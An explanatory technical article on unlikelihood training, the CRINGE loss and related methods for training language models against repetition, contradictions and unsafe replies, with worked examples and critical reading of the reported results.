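# Unlikelihood training and the CRINGE loss: Jason Weston's work on teaching language models what not to say

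## Why good examples alone leave faults in a language model

Unlikelihood training, the CRINGE loss and the pairwise CRINGE loss are three methods for teaching a language model what it should not write. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one by adjusting it until it assigns a high probability to a large body of human writing, so every example it learns from is a good one. Between 2019 and 2023, Jason Weston and co-authors at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) and New York University looked for ways to use bad examples too. They began with a narrow fault, the tendency of models to repeat themselves, then worked on contradictions, unsafe replies and people's preferences between replies.

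Weston is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research group. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 paper on AI agents that build training data, lists him there as last author. Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) also billed him as a visiting research professor at New York University for a December 2025 talk. He is the last author of the four papers on negative examples, each of which somebody else led. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method, with Sean Welleck and Ilia Kulikov contributing equally. *Don’t Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2020), with Margaret Li as first author, applied it to dialogue in June 2020. Leo Adolphs led the CRINGE paper, which Meta's *Jason Weston*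 page dates to August 2023, and Jing Xu led the pairwise version, which followed in December 2023. Weston has since turned to models that help to improve themselves. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people should stay involved in that work as research partners.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the text so far is "The ship sailed to" and only three tokens can follow: "Spain" with a logit of 2, "New" with 1 and "port" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are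 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Likelihood training, the standard method, raises the probability of each token that comes next in a human-written text. For a text of T tokens it minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. If the training text continues with "New York", the loss at this step is −log 0.245, or 1.41. The training step pushes the logit of "New" up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. That makes +0.755 for "New", −0.665 for "Spain" and −0.090 for "port".

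So likelihood training does lower the probabilities of other tokens, but without regard to whether they are wrong. It lowers "Spain" the most, although ships do sail to Spain, because the model had given it more probability than the other alternatives. It would have lowered an insult or nonsense with the same logit by the same amount. Over millions of texts, the effect on "Spain" evens out because other texts do continue that way, and the model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in its data. The model gets no other information about which tokens are wrong.

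Researchers usually evaluate this kind of training by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

Training sets the probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to choose tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, here "Spain". Beam search keeps several partial texts and ranks them by their total probability. Suppose "York" follows "New" with probability 0.9, while the most probable token after "Spain" has a probability of only 0.3. Then "New York" scores 0.245 × 0.9 = 0.22 and ranks higher than the best continuation of "Spain", which scores 0.665 × 0.3 = 0.20. Nucleus sampling draws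 at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set is "Spain" and "New", which together have a probability of 0.91, so "port" cannot be chosen.

### The repetition that started the work

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it 50-token openings from articles outside the training set and had it write the next 100 tokens. Their main measure of repetition was the share of 4-grams, or runs of four consecutive tokens, that repeat an earlier one in the same text. For example, "we are going to crash we are going to crash" contains seven 4-grams, two of which are repeats, so it scores 2/7, or 29%. When the model was given a passage in which a crash was imminent, it wrote "We're going to crash"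 repeatedly, and its continuation scored 79%.

With greedy decoding, on average about 43% of the 4-grams in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. A 100-token continuation contains 97 4-grams, so this is about 42 repeats per model passage and an average of about one every two human passages. Results on a separate test set were similar, at 44.2% for the model and 0.6% for human text.

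Beam search made the looping worse, raising the figure to 52.3% on the test set. It is designed to find more probable text than greedy decoding does, so the increase suggests that the model rated looping text as more probable than the alternatives.

Nor was this a poor model for its day. Its perplexity on the test set was 25.64, close to the 24.92 of a leading system. The medium-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had seen far more text and still scored 50.6% on a similar test. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia with the ordinary likelihood objective, its perplexity fell from 20.75 to 15.82, a large gain, while its repetition only came down to 46.0%. Getting better at predicting human text and getting better at writing without loops were evidently different things. (All these figures describe models of 2019, and say little about how often a current model repeats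 itself.)

The researchers found a second, milder form of the fault in single predictions. They fed the model human text and looked at its top choice for each next token. That choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token the human author wrote. The top choices included only 11,600 distinct tokens, against 18,900 in the human text. The model also chose common words too often and rare words too seldom. Earlier work had linked that kind of imbalance to readers finding machine text dull.

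These single-token comparisons need some caution, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when its lead is slight. If "the" were the most likely token at every position, with a probability of 10%, greedy decoding from a perfectly accurate model would pick it every time, while people would write it one time in ten. Some of the gap between 62% and 49%, and some of the missing vocabulary, could therefore appear even if every probability were exactly right. The loops are harder to explain this way. One of the model's continuations lists languages and gets stuck on "Portuguese", repeating it dozens of times. A human author who had somehow got that far would be unlikely to carry on, yet the model still ranked another "Portuguese" first.

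### The case against the training objective

Nobody had settled the cause of these faults in 2019, and Welleck and colleagues list three explanations that others had proposed. The first is that the Transformer architecture may inherently favour repetition. The second is that people do not write the most predictable text available to them, so any procedure that searches for the most predictable text will produce something unnatural. The third is that training on fixed collections of text cannot take account of what people use language for.

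Weston and his coauthors argue that the other proposed causes may all contribute to these faults, but that a primary cause is the likelihood objective, partly because it optimizes the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first. Suppose that at one position the right token has a probability of 0.40 and a rival has 0.45, while at another position the right token has 0.20 and no rival has more than 0.10. The loss is 0.92 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, so likelihood training penalizes the second much more heavily, even though greedy decoding picks the right token only in the second.

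The other problem concerns whole sequences. During likelihood training, the model predicts only one token ahead, always from a human-written beginning. When it generates text, it predicts each token from a context that includes the tokens it has already produced. Once it repeats something needlessly, the repeat becomes part of that context, so the model has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data, and errors accumulate. The loss doesn't correct these errors because it is never computed on text the model wrote.

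As evidence, the researchers report that repetition fell steeply when they switched to unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty on unwanted tokens to the objective. I think most readers will find the description of the two flaws convincing, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear that these flaws cause the repetition.

A penalty on repeats should reduce them whether the architecture, the data or the objective caused them, so its success does not show which one did. Both models in the experiments were Transformers, so the results also cannot show how much the architecture contributes. They do show that a developer can remove much of the repetition by changing only the objective, which may be the more useful finding in practice.

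### Why a new decoding method leaves the model as it was

A simpler remedy was to keep the training and change the decoding method, which worked well as measured by repetition. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary likelihood-trained model repeated only 1.5% of its 4-grams on the test set, not very far above the human rate of 0.6%. At a threshold of 0.3, which allows much less randomness, it repeated 27.3%. The model's faults therefore seem to lie mainly in its highest-ranked tokens, which greedy decoding and beam search favor. If its probabilities were wrong everywhere, sampling from most of the distribution should have produced many loops.

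Random sampling, however, lowered the chance that the decoder picked the same next token as the human author, from 39.5% with greedy decoding to 28.8% with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The sampled continuations also contained 26,900 distinct tokens, compared with 19,800 in human text. Welleck and colleagues take such an excess as a sign that the sampling threshold may be too high. Another common fix, beam blocking, stops loops by preventing the decoder from producing any n-gram it has already produced. But it also prevents legitimate repetition, such as repeating a ship's full name in an article about that ship.

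None of these remedies changes the model. In the example of the ship sailing to Spain, nucleus sampling at 0.9 drops "port" and rescales the other two tokens, so that "Spain" has a 73% chance of being drawn. The model's logit for "Spain" is still 2 and its probability still 0.665, so returning to greedy decoding brings back the old behaviour. This matters for tasks such as machine translation, where developers preferred beam search and had little use for random variety. The researchers note that even with sampling, the unchanged model often repeats itself in phrases that mean much the same thing, which a count of identical 4-grams will miss.

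### Three kinds of training signal

A program can find a repeated 4-gram by counting, so the 2019 work could use a simple rule instead of human labels to pick out the tokens to penalise. Li and colleagues list four faults in the dialogue models of 2020: copying too much from the conversation so far, repetition within a reply, overuse of common words, and logical flaws. For the first three, they could compare the model's output with the statistics of human text and penalise the difference. This comparison can miss logical flaws, since a contradiction can consist entirely of ordinary words at ordinary frequencies, so for those they used collected data of what a model should not do.

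What a model can learn therefore depends on what its training data records. For example, a chatbot might say it is allergic to fur, and a user might then ask whether it has any pets. The table shows how this exchange would look in each kind of training data.

| Training signal | What one item contains | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | "No, my allergy rules them out", as a reply to imitate | Likelihood training |
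| Binary feedback | "Yes, two dogs", with the label "bad" | Unlikelihood training on contradictions; the CRINGE loss |
| Preference pair | Both replies, with a label saying that the first is better | The pairwise CRINGE loss; DPO |

The original unlikelihood training fits partly in each of the first two rows, because it starts with only good examples and uses a rule to assign the "bad" labels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a rival method, learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model (a model trained to score replies as people would).

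Binary feedback is easy to collect because a person has to judge only one reply at a time. But probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes a bad reply less likely, other replies must become more likely, and a "bad" label doesn't specify which. A preference pair includes an alternative, but ranks it only relative to the other reply. If both replies are rude, a model trained on the pair may become more likely to give the less rude one. A good and a bad reply to the same prompt can always be combined into a preference pair, but a pair can't be converted back into good and bad labels without asking the annotator again, because it doesn't record whether the better reply was any good.

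## Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens

Unlikelihood training keeps the ordinary likelihood loss and adds a penalty for tokens that the developer doesn't want. If $C_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at position t, the loss at that position is

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The second sum is the unlikelihood loss, and α sets its weight. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one with 0.6 adds 0.92, and one with 0.99 adds 4.6. The penalty therefore falls mainly on unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce.

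A few months earlier, He and Glass (2019) had tried something similar on chatbots in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They listed 500 malicious sentences, such as "i will kill you", and used a search program to find inputs that made one of them a probable reply from the model. Then they trained the model to lower the log-probability of that reply. On technical-support chats about Ubuntu, this training reduced the search's success rate on a second list of similar sentences from 12.6% to 2%.

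The two penalties behave differently once a token has become improbable. Negative training lowers log p, which pushes the token's logit down by 1 − p, while the unlikelihood loss pushes it down by p. At a probability of 0.6 these are similar, 0.4 and 0.6, but at 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.01. Because negative training pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable, it needs a limit. He and Glass stopped penalizing a reply as soon as it no longer counted as probable, and mixed in ordinary training on human replies. Even so, common words such as "you" and "i" became too improbable in normal text, because they appear in so many insults. They exempted these words, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" was penalized.

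### What happens to the other tokens

Suppose that four tokens can come next. The right one has a probability of 0.2, an unwanted one has 0.6, and the other two have 0.15 and 0.05. The table gives the push on each logit when α = 1, and the probabilities that would result if a training step moved the logits by exactly these amounts.

| Token | Probability before | Push, likelihood only | Probability after | Push, with unlikelihood | Probability after |
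|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.47 | +1.1 | 0.60 |
| Unwanted | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −1.2 | 0.18 |
| Bystander | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.14 | +0.075 | 0.16 |
| Bystander | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes the unwanted token's logit down by a further 0.6. It also pushes every other token's logit up by that token's probability times $\alpha\, p_{neg}/(1-p_{neg})$, where $p_{neg}$ is the probability of the unwanted token. Here the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the right token gains 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The larger bystander gains 0.225, which is more than the 0.15 it would have lost, so its logit now rises. The smaller bystander's logit rises too.

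With α = 1, this reversal happens whenever a single unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. In general the threshold is 1/(1 + α), so with α = 9 it is 0.1. The effects of several unwanted tokens add up, and can raise the bystanders even when no single token reaches the threshold. The loss does not depend on whether the bystanders make sense, which is the weakness that the CRINGE loss later addressed.

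### Penalising repeats in human text and in the model's own

The loss does not specify which tokens are unwanted, so Welleck and colleagues used two rules to choose them. Their token-level version works on human text. At each position, it treats every token that appeared earlier in the passage as unwanted, except the actual next token. In "the cat sat on the mat", the unwanted tokens at "mat" are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". If the next word were "cat" instead, the rule would exempt "cat" at that position. Common words soon appear in any long passage, so the rule lowers their probability too, which suited the researchers because the model overused them.

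The token-level version trains the model only on contexts that people wrote. In the sequence-level version, the model reads 50 tokens of human text and writes the next 100 by greedy decoding. A program then marks every token in an n-gram that the model has already written, and training applies the unlikelihood loss to those tokens. Because there is no human continuation to imitate, the probability taken from a repeated token goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had. About half of the updates still use the loss from the original training, which keeps the model from drifting. The procedure took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

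The table shows the results on the test portion of Wikitext-103, the researchers' collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
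| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, but that figure compares the new model under beam search with the old one under greedy decoding. The reduction is 87% when both models use greedy decoding and 98% when both use beam search, so the reported figure overstates the reduction only for greedy decoding.

Most of the improvement came from training on the model's own text, and the small increase in perplexity came from the token-level rule. The effect on perplexity was worse for GPT-2. Sequence-level training reduced its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, with a perplexity of 18.49. Perplexity was 20.75 before any fine-tuning and 15.82 after ordinary likelihood training on the same articles, so adding the penalty lost more than half of the improvement that likelihood training had achieved.

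Unlikelihood training can reduce repetition even when it doesn't target repeats. In a side experiment, the researchers penalised a random 10% of the tokens the model wrote. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 42.9% to 25.3% on the validation articles, compared with 13.0% when they penalised actual repeats. One plausible reason is that the push against a token is proportional to its probability, and a model stuck in a loop gives the next repeat a very high probability, so even a random penalty affects loops most. When they penalised 90% of the tokens, greedy repetition was 43.4%, about where it started.

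The method can also reduce repetition too far, to below the human rate. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the model trained with both penalties repeated 0.07% of its 4-grams, about a ninth of the rate in human text.

### What human judges preferred

Counts of 4-grams don't measure the quality of the text, so the researchers showed crowdworkers an opening with two continuations and asked which was more natural. The crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the likelihood-trained model in 41 of 50 comparisons, with beam search for both. The margin is convincing, but the likelihood-trained model was a very weak baseline, since half of its output was repetitive loops.

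Nucleus sampling was the serious competitor, because it had already removed most loops without any retraining. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood training to nucleus sampling by 47 to 33, or 59%. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in seven, so the result is not statistically significant. A small group of language-processing researchers, who did not know which model was which, favoured unlikelihood training by 30 to 6, or 83%. Against beam blocking, it won by 50 to 34 among crowdworkers, again not significant, and by 25 to 9 among the researchers. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, in the abstract of its 2020 conference version, presents the method as better than both alternatives. That claim rests mainly on a few dozen judgements by specialists, who may well notice faults that other readers don't mind.

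### Repetition and vocabulary in dialogue

Li and colleagues applied the method to dialogue, using a model pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. The model did worst on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. Repeated n-grams made up 61.7% of its answers, compared with 1.0% of human ones. Sequence-level unlikelihood training cut this to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. The answers also shared more words with the human answers, and evaluators judged them better.

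On another task, where the model chats about a passage from Wikipedia, the likelihood-trained model copied 44.1% of its n-grams from the conversation and the passage, compared with 16.0% for people. A penalty on copying reduced this to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both copying and repetition reduced copying less, to 31.3%, but also lowered repetition to 0.9%.

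The overuse of common words needed a finer instrument, since nobody wants a model that avoids "the". Li and colleagues gave each token its own weight,

$$\beta(c) = p_{model}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{model}(c)}{p_{human}(c)}$$

where the two probabilities are the token's share of the model's recent output and of human text. A word that makes up 6% of the model's output and 4% of human text gets a weight of 0.024. At 12% against 4% the weight would be 0.13. Words that the model doesn't overuse get no penalty.

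With α at 1,000, the largest value tested, the most frequent words fell from 49.1% of the model's output to 39.9%, almost exactly matching the 40.0% in human text. But the difference went mostly to moderately common words, which rose from 28.2% to 33.9%, above the human 30%. The rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, compared with 10% in human text. The loss penalizes overused words but has no term that raises the probability of underused ones. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4, rather more than the "small cost" the researchers describe. At α = 10, perplexity was 11.9, but the share of the most frequent words had fallen only about a third of the way to the human level.

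### Scoring contradictions

To train against contradictions, Li and colleagues used sentence pairs that people had labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. They used ordinary likelihood training on the consistent pairs and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs.

To test the result, the researchers gave the model a first sentence and two candidate replies, and recorded which reply had the lower perplexity. Before unlikelihood training, the model favoured a neutral reply over a contradiction only 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attributed this to shared words. After "I do not like running", the reply "I love running" stays on the subject, whereas a neutral reply may not. Unlikelihood training raised the figure to 78%. The average perplexity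 of the contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of the neutral replies rose only from 36.7 to 39.4.

One pair of examples is more persuasive than the averages. In the first, a speaker says they like watching sports but do not like running. The likelihood-trained model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it slightly favoured the contradiction. After unlikelihood training, the perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4. When the speaker does like running, the order is reversed, with 3.1 for "I love running" and 247.1 for "I despise running". The model's scores depended on what the speaker had said before, so it had not just learned to avoid one of the sentences.

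The effect was weaker when the model had a whole conversation as context. It favoured neutral replies 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%, and the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5.

These figures all come from having the model score sentences it didn't write. In conversation, a model chooses among all possible replies, so it could score both test sentences sensibly and still produce a third that contradicts what it said earlier. Li and colleagues had people judge the work on repetition and vocabulary, but they don't report how often the retrained model contradicted itself in its own replies. The experiment shows that the penalty can teach a model to recognise many contradictions, but it doesn't show how much that improves the model's conversation.

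### Repetition in current models

Language models in 2026 still get stuck repeating themselves. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). One of the smaller models, asked for the 88 constellations, looped in 7 of 8 runs. In one case it listed 47 entries, mostly correct, and then answered "Volans" for the remaining 41. Models that reason at length before answering also loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), every such model in the study looped when sampling had little randomness, and smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family.

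Researchers have not settled what causes repetition either. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two camps, one that blames repetition in the training text and one that blames the internal workings of the trained network. Some in the first camp argue that repetitive data also underlies the 2019 explanation, which attributed repetition to the likelihood objective.

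The usual quick fix is a repetition penalty at decoding time, which lowers the score of any token the model has already used. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty ruined computer code, which has to repeat the same commands. In 22 of 30 attempts at one program, a Gemma model kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its syntax grew increasingly broken. The model also garbled its refusals, writing "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty left the code intact, but the failures under the strong one show why a developer might prefer to change the model itself.

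Some researchers still use unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. In November 2026, He, Yi and colleagues added it to the training of Qwen3 models on mathematics problems (*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*). They collected replies in which the model had written the same segment at least three times, and penalised the repetition in the context where it had occurred. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 7.55% to 2.92%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 23.66% against 22.99%. A separate loss that taught the model when to stop and when to continue raised accuracy much more. With both losses, accuracy reached 27.82%, although 4.77% of answers hit the limit.

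Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, got worse results from the token-level version. They worked with older Llama models from which they had pruned a quarter of the width to reduce the compute needed to run them, which makes looping more common. They measured the share of texts in which one repeated phrase takes up at least 30% of the text. Unlikelihood training lowered this share from 7.3% to 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 1.1% to 1.5% for Llama 2 13B and from 2.0% to 3.1% for a version of Llama 3.1 that follows instructions. He and colleagues had penalised loops the model itself had produced, while the token-level version penalises all earlier tokens in the training text. The contrast fits the 2019 results, where training on the model's own text produced most of the improvement, though the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

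Lee and colleagues got better results with a method that also supplies a replacement for the unwanted text. They found the point where a pruned model's loop began, had the unpruned model continue from there, and trained the pruned model to give that continuation a higher probability than the loop. The three rates fell to 2.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%.

*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from the company Liquid AI, narrows this down to a single token. Its method finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that one position. It adapts a technique from *Antislop*, a project against overused phrases. In an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, looping on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. These training experiments all used fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't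 show how well either approach would work on the biggest systems.

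## The CRINGE loss contrasts an unwanted token with a likely alternative

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that unlikelihood training raises the probability of irrelevant tokens, meaning those that are neither the correct next token nor unwanted. The unwanted tokens in their work are recent ones that the model might wrongly repeat. They warned that the model may next produce an irrelevant token by mistake.

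They also found that when a position has several unwanted tokens, the penalty on each one raises all the others. Suppose one unwanted token has a probability of 0.6 and another has 0.1. The weaker token's own penalty pushes its logit down by 0.1, but the penalty on the stronger token pushes it up by 0.15. The unlikelihood loss alone therefore makes the weaker token more likely, and its logit falls only because the ordinary likelihood loss pushes it down by another 0.1.

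Their alternative compares the unwanted tokens directly with the correct one:

$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c \in C_t} \exp(s_c - s_{x_t})\Bigr)$$

Here $s$ is a logit, $x_t$ is the correct token and $C_t$ contains the 60 tokens before it. The irrelevant tokens don't appear in the formula, so the loss doesn't push their logits up or down. Jiang and colleagues added this loss to the likelihood loss and fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 0.80% of the model's 4-grams were repeats, compared with 14.42% for the best unlikelihood variant and 1.14% in human text.

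That comparison probably makes the new loss look better than it is. The researchers had to train the unlikelihood model at a lower learning rate, because at a higher one it repeated less but often wrote gibberish. Welleck and colleagues had reduced repetition in the medium-sized GPT-2 to 4.2%. When crowdworkers compared continuations with little repetition, they preferred the contrastive model to the unlikelihood model by 48% to 43%, which is not a significant difference.

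However, the contrastive model had much higher perplexity than the unlikelihood model on short passages. On passages of 50 tokens its perplexity was 64.01, against 27.41 for unlikelihood, though the two were nearly equal on passages of 512 tokens. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between training and test passages. Another likely reason is that they applied the contrastive loss only to the first 150 tokens of each training passage. A 50-token test passage falls entirely within that range, while most of a 512-token passage falls outside it.

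### Drawing the alternative from the model

This loss needs to know the correct token. Human text supplies one at every position, but a bad reply doesn't.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, filled the gap with the model's own predictions. (The paper first appeared in November 2022, earlier than the date on Meta's page.) For each token of a bad reply, the training program takes the model's k most probable next tokens, leaving out the unwanted one. It draws one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and treats it as if it were correct. The loss is then

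$$L = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\bigr)$$

where $s^-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s^+$ that of the drawn token. The researchers set k to 5 in the experiments on safety and contradiction. Good replies still get the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight α again sets how much the bad ones count.

The loss pushes the unwanted token's logit down and the drawn token's logit up by the same amount, which is the unwanted token's probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If the unwanted token has probability 0.6 and the drawn token 0.2, the push is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Changing each logit by exactly that amount would take the unwanted token to 0.31 and the drawn one to 0.47. The loss doesn't push any other logit, but a third token at 0.15 would still rise to 0.17 because the probabilities have to add up to one.

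The table compares the downward push on an unwanted token under three losses, including He and Glass's negative training.

| Unwanted token | Drawn alternative | Unlikelihood | CRINGE | Negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.999 |

The middle row shows the main practical difference. When the model spreads its probability over many tokens, an unwanted token at 0.02 may be as likely as any other. Unlikelihood training barely penalizes it, while the CRINGE loss keeps penalizing it until it ranks clearly below the alternative. The penalty then fades, so the CRINGE loss doesn't need the stopping rule that negative training needed.

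A single draw overstates how well the CRINGE loss addresses the objection about irrelevant tokens. Suppose the alternatives to the unwanted token have probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. The program draws them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time, so their average upward pushes are 0.375, 0.30 and 0.115. Under unlikelihood training, the pushes would be 0.30, 0.225 and 0.075, which is nearly the same pattern. Tokens outside the top k get no push, but those inside it rise whether or not they make sense.

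The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model's top few tokens. If the unwanted token is an insult and the second most likely token is another insult, the loss will often promote the second one. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to offer reasonable candidates. They tested models of 400 million and about 3 billion parameters but did not fully analyse how model quality affects the method.

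### When the label covers harmless words

Labelling a whole reply as bad also penalises the parts that are acceptable. When the chatbot with the fur allergy answers "Yes, two dogs", training penalises the harmless comma along with "dogs".

Suppose that only a comma or an exclamation mark can follow "Yes", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In a bad reply, both the unlikelihood loss and the CRINGE loss push the comma down by 0.9. In a good reply, likelihood training pushes it up by 0.1. If "Yes," is equally common in good and bad replies and α is 1, these pushes balance when the comma's probability has fallen to 0.5. With ten good replies for each bad one, they balance at 0.91. The loss itself doesn't protect harmless words, which survive because they also appear in good examples. Rarer harmless words may fare worse under the CRINGE loss, which can push a token with a probability of 0.02 down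 by 0.5.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, labelled only the offending tokens. They tested unlikelihood training, but not the CRINGE loss, on a 220-million-parameter model that wrote replies to online comments. Even with these labels, unlikelihood training left a stray "??" in 5.4% of the replies. Their own method specifies where the probability should go. It removes the unwanted token from the original model's predictions, rescales the rest to add up to one, and trains the model to match the result. If the alternatives have probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the targets are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, the same proportions in which the CRINGE program draws them. Where no token is unwanted, the target is the original prediction, so training doesn't push down the comma's probability.

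One version of this method reduced toxic replies from 8.2% to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% for unlikelihood training, and produced "??" 3 times instead of 1,122. It needs someone to mark the offending words, but Zhang and colleagues cite a study of long answers in which this took annotators about as long as judging the whole text.

### Training on the model's own replies

The "iterative" in the name refers to retraining the model on its own labelled replies. Adolphs and colleagues first train the model on the original labelled data. The model then writes new replies to the same prompts, a classifier labels each one good or bad, and the researchers add these to the data and train again. The classifier is trained on the original human labels, so repeating the process needs no further human labelling. The researchers ran at most two rounds.

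A second round can catch errors that the first one creates. If the first round replaced one insult with another, the model will now write the new one, and the classifier can label it bad. The new examples are also mistakes the model is likely to make, which may make them more useful. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that models learn much more from plausible but wrong answers than from other negative examples. In one phase of training, each extra negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one.

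### Results on safety and contradiction

The main alternative in the tests was DIRECTOR (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), another method from Weston's group. It gives the language model a second output layer that estimates, for every possible next token, whether the text would still be acceptable. The decoder multiplies this estimate by the token's probability. An insult with a probability of 0.6 and an acceptability of 0.3 scores 0.18, while a polite word with a probability of 0.2 and an acceptability of 0.95 scores 0.19 and ranks higher. DIRECTOR requires a change to the model's architecture, while the CRINGE loss needs only a few lines of new training code.

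For the safety test, the researchers gave a 400-million-parameter chatbot toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and had a classifier judge its replies. The chatbot had learned from Reddit, where people often answer abuse with abuse. For the contradiction test, they used dialogues from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), in which paid workers continued conversations so that a speaker contradicted an earlier remark.

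| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, full loop | 99.9% | 96.5% |

On safety, the CRINGE loss was about level with DIRECTOR and well ahead of unlikelihood training after one round, and it took the lead after the second. Performance in ordinary conversation did not get worse. The F1 score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words a reply shares with a human one, was 16.6 after the full loop of safety training, compared with 15.9 for the baseline.

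But a safe reply is not necessarily a good one. The CRINGE model answered one obscene comment with "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?"

The third test used general conversation, in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. The gains were much smaller. The average F1 was 14.9 for the baseline, 17.5 for unlikelihood training and 17.8 for the CRINGE loss, with or without the second round. On topics absent from the training data, the second round lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8, below the 18.5 of unlikelihood training. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted, learning details of its training conversations that don't carry over to new ones. Perplexity also rose from 9.5 to 10.8 in the second round, which is consistent with overfitting.

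### A classifier that both teaches and grades

The 99.9% safety score should be discounted because the classifier that labelled the replies for the second round of training also graded the final test. Any kind of abuse the classifier missed would have entered the training data as a good example and then counted as safe in the results.

Nie and colleagues had already shown that such a score can be very misleading. They used a contradiction classifier to pick the best of a chatbot's sampled replies, and then to grade the replies it had picked. According to the classifier, contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but human judges found a drop from only 31.8% to 25.6%. Choosing among finished replies differs from training on labels, but both favor replies that the classifier does not flag.

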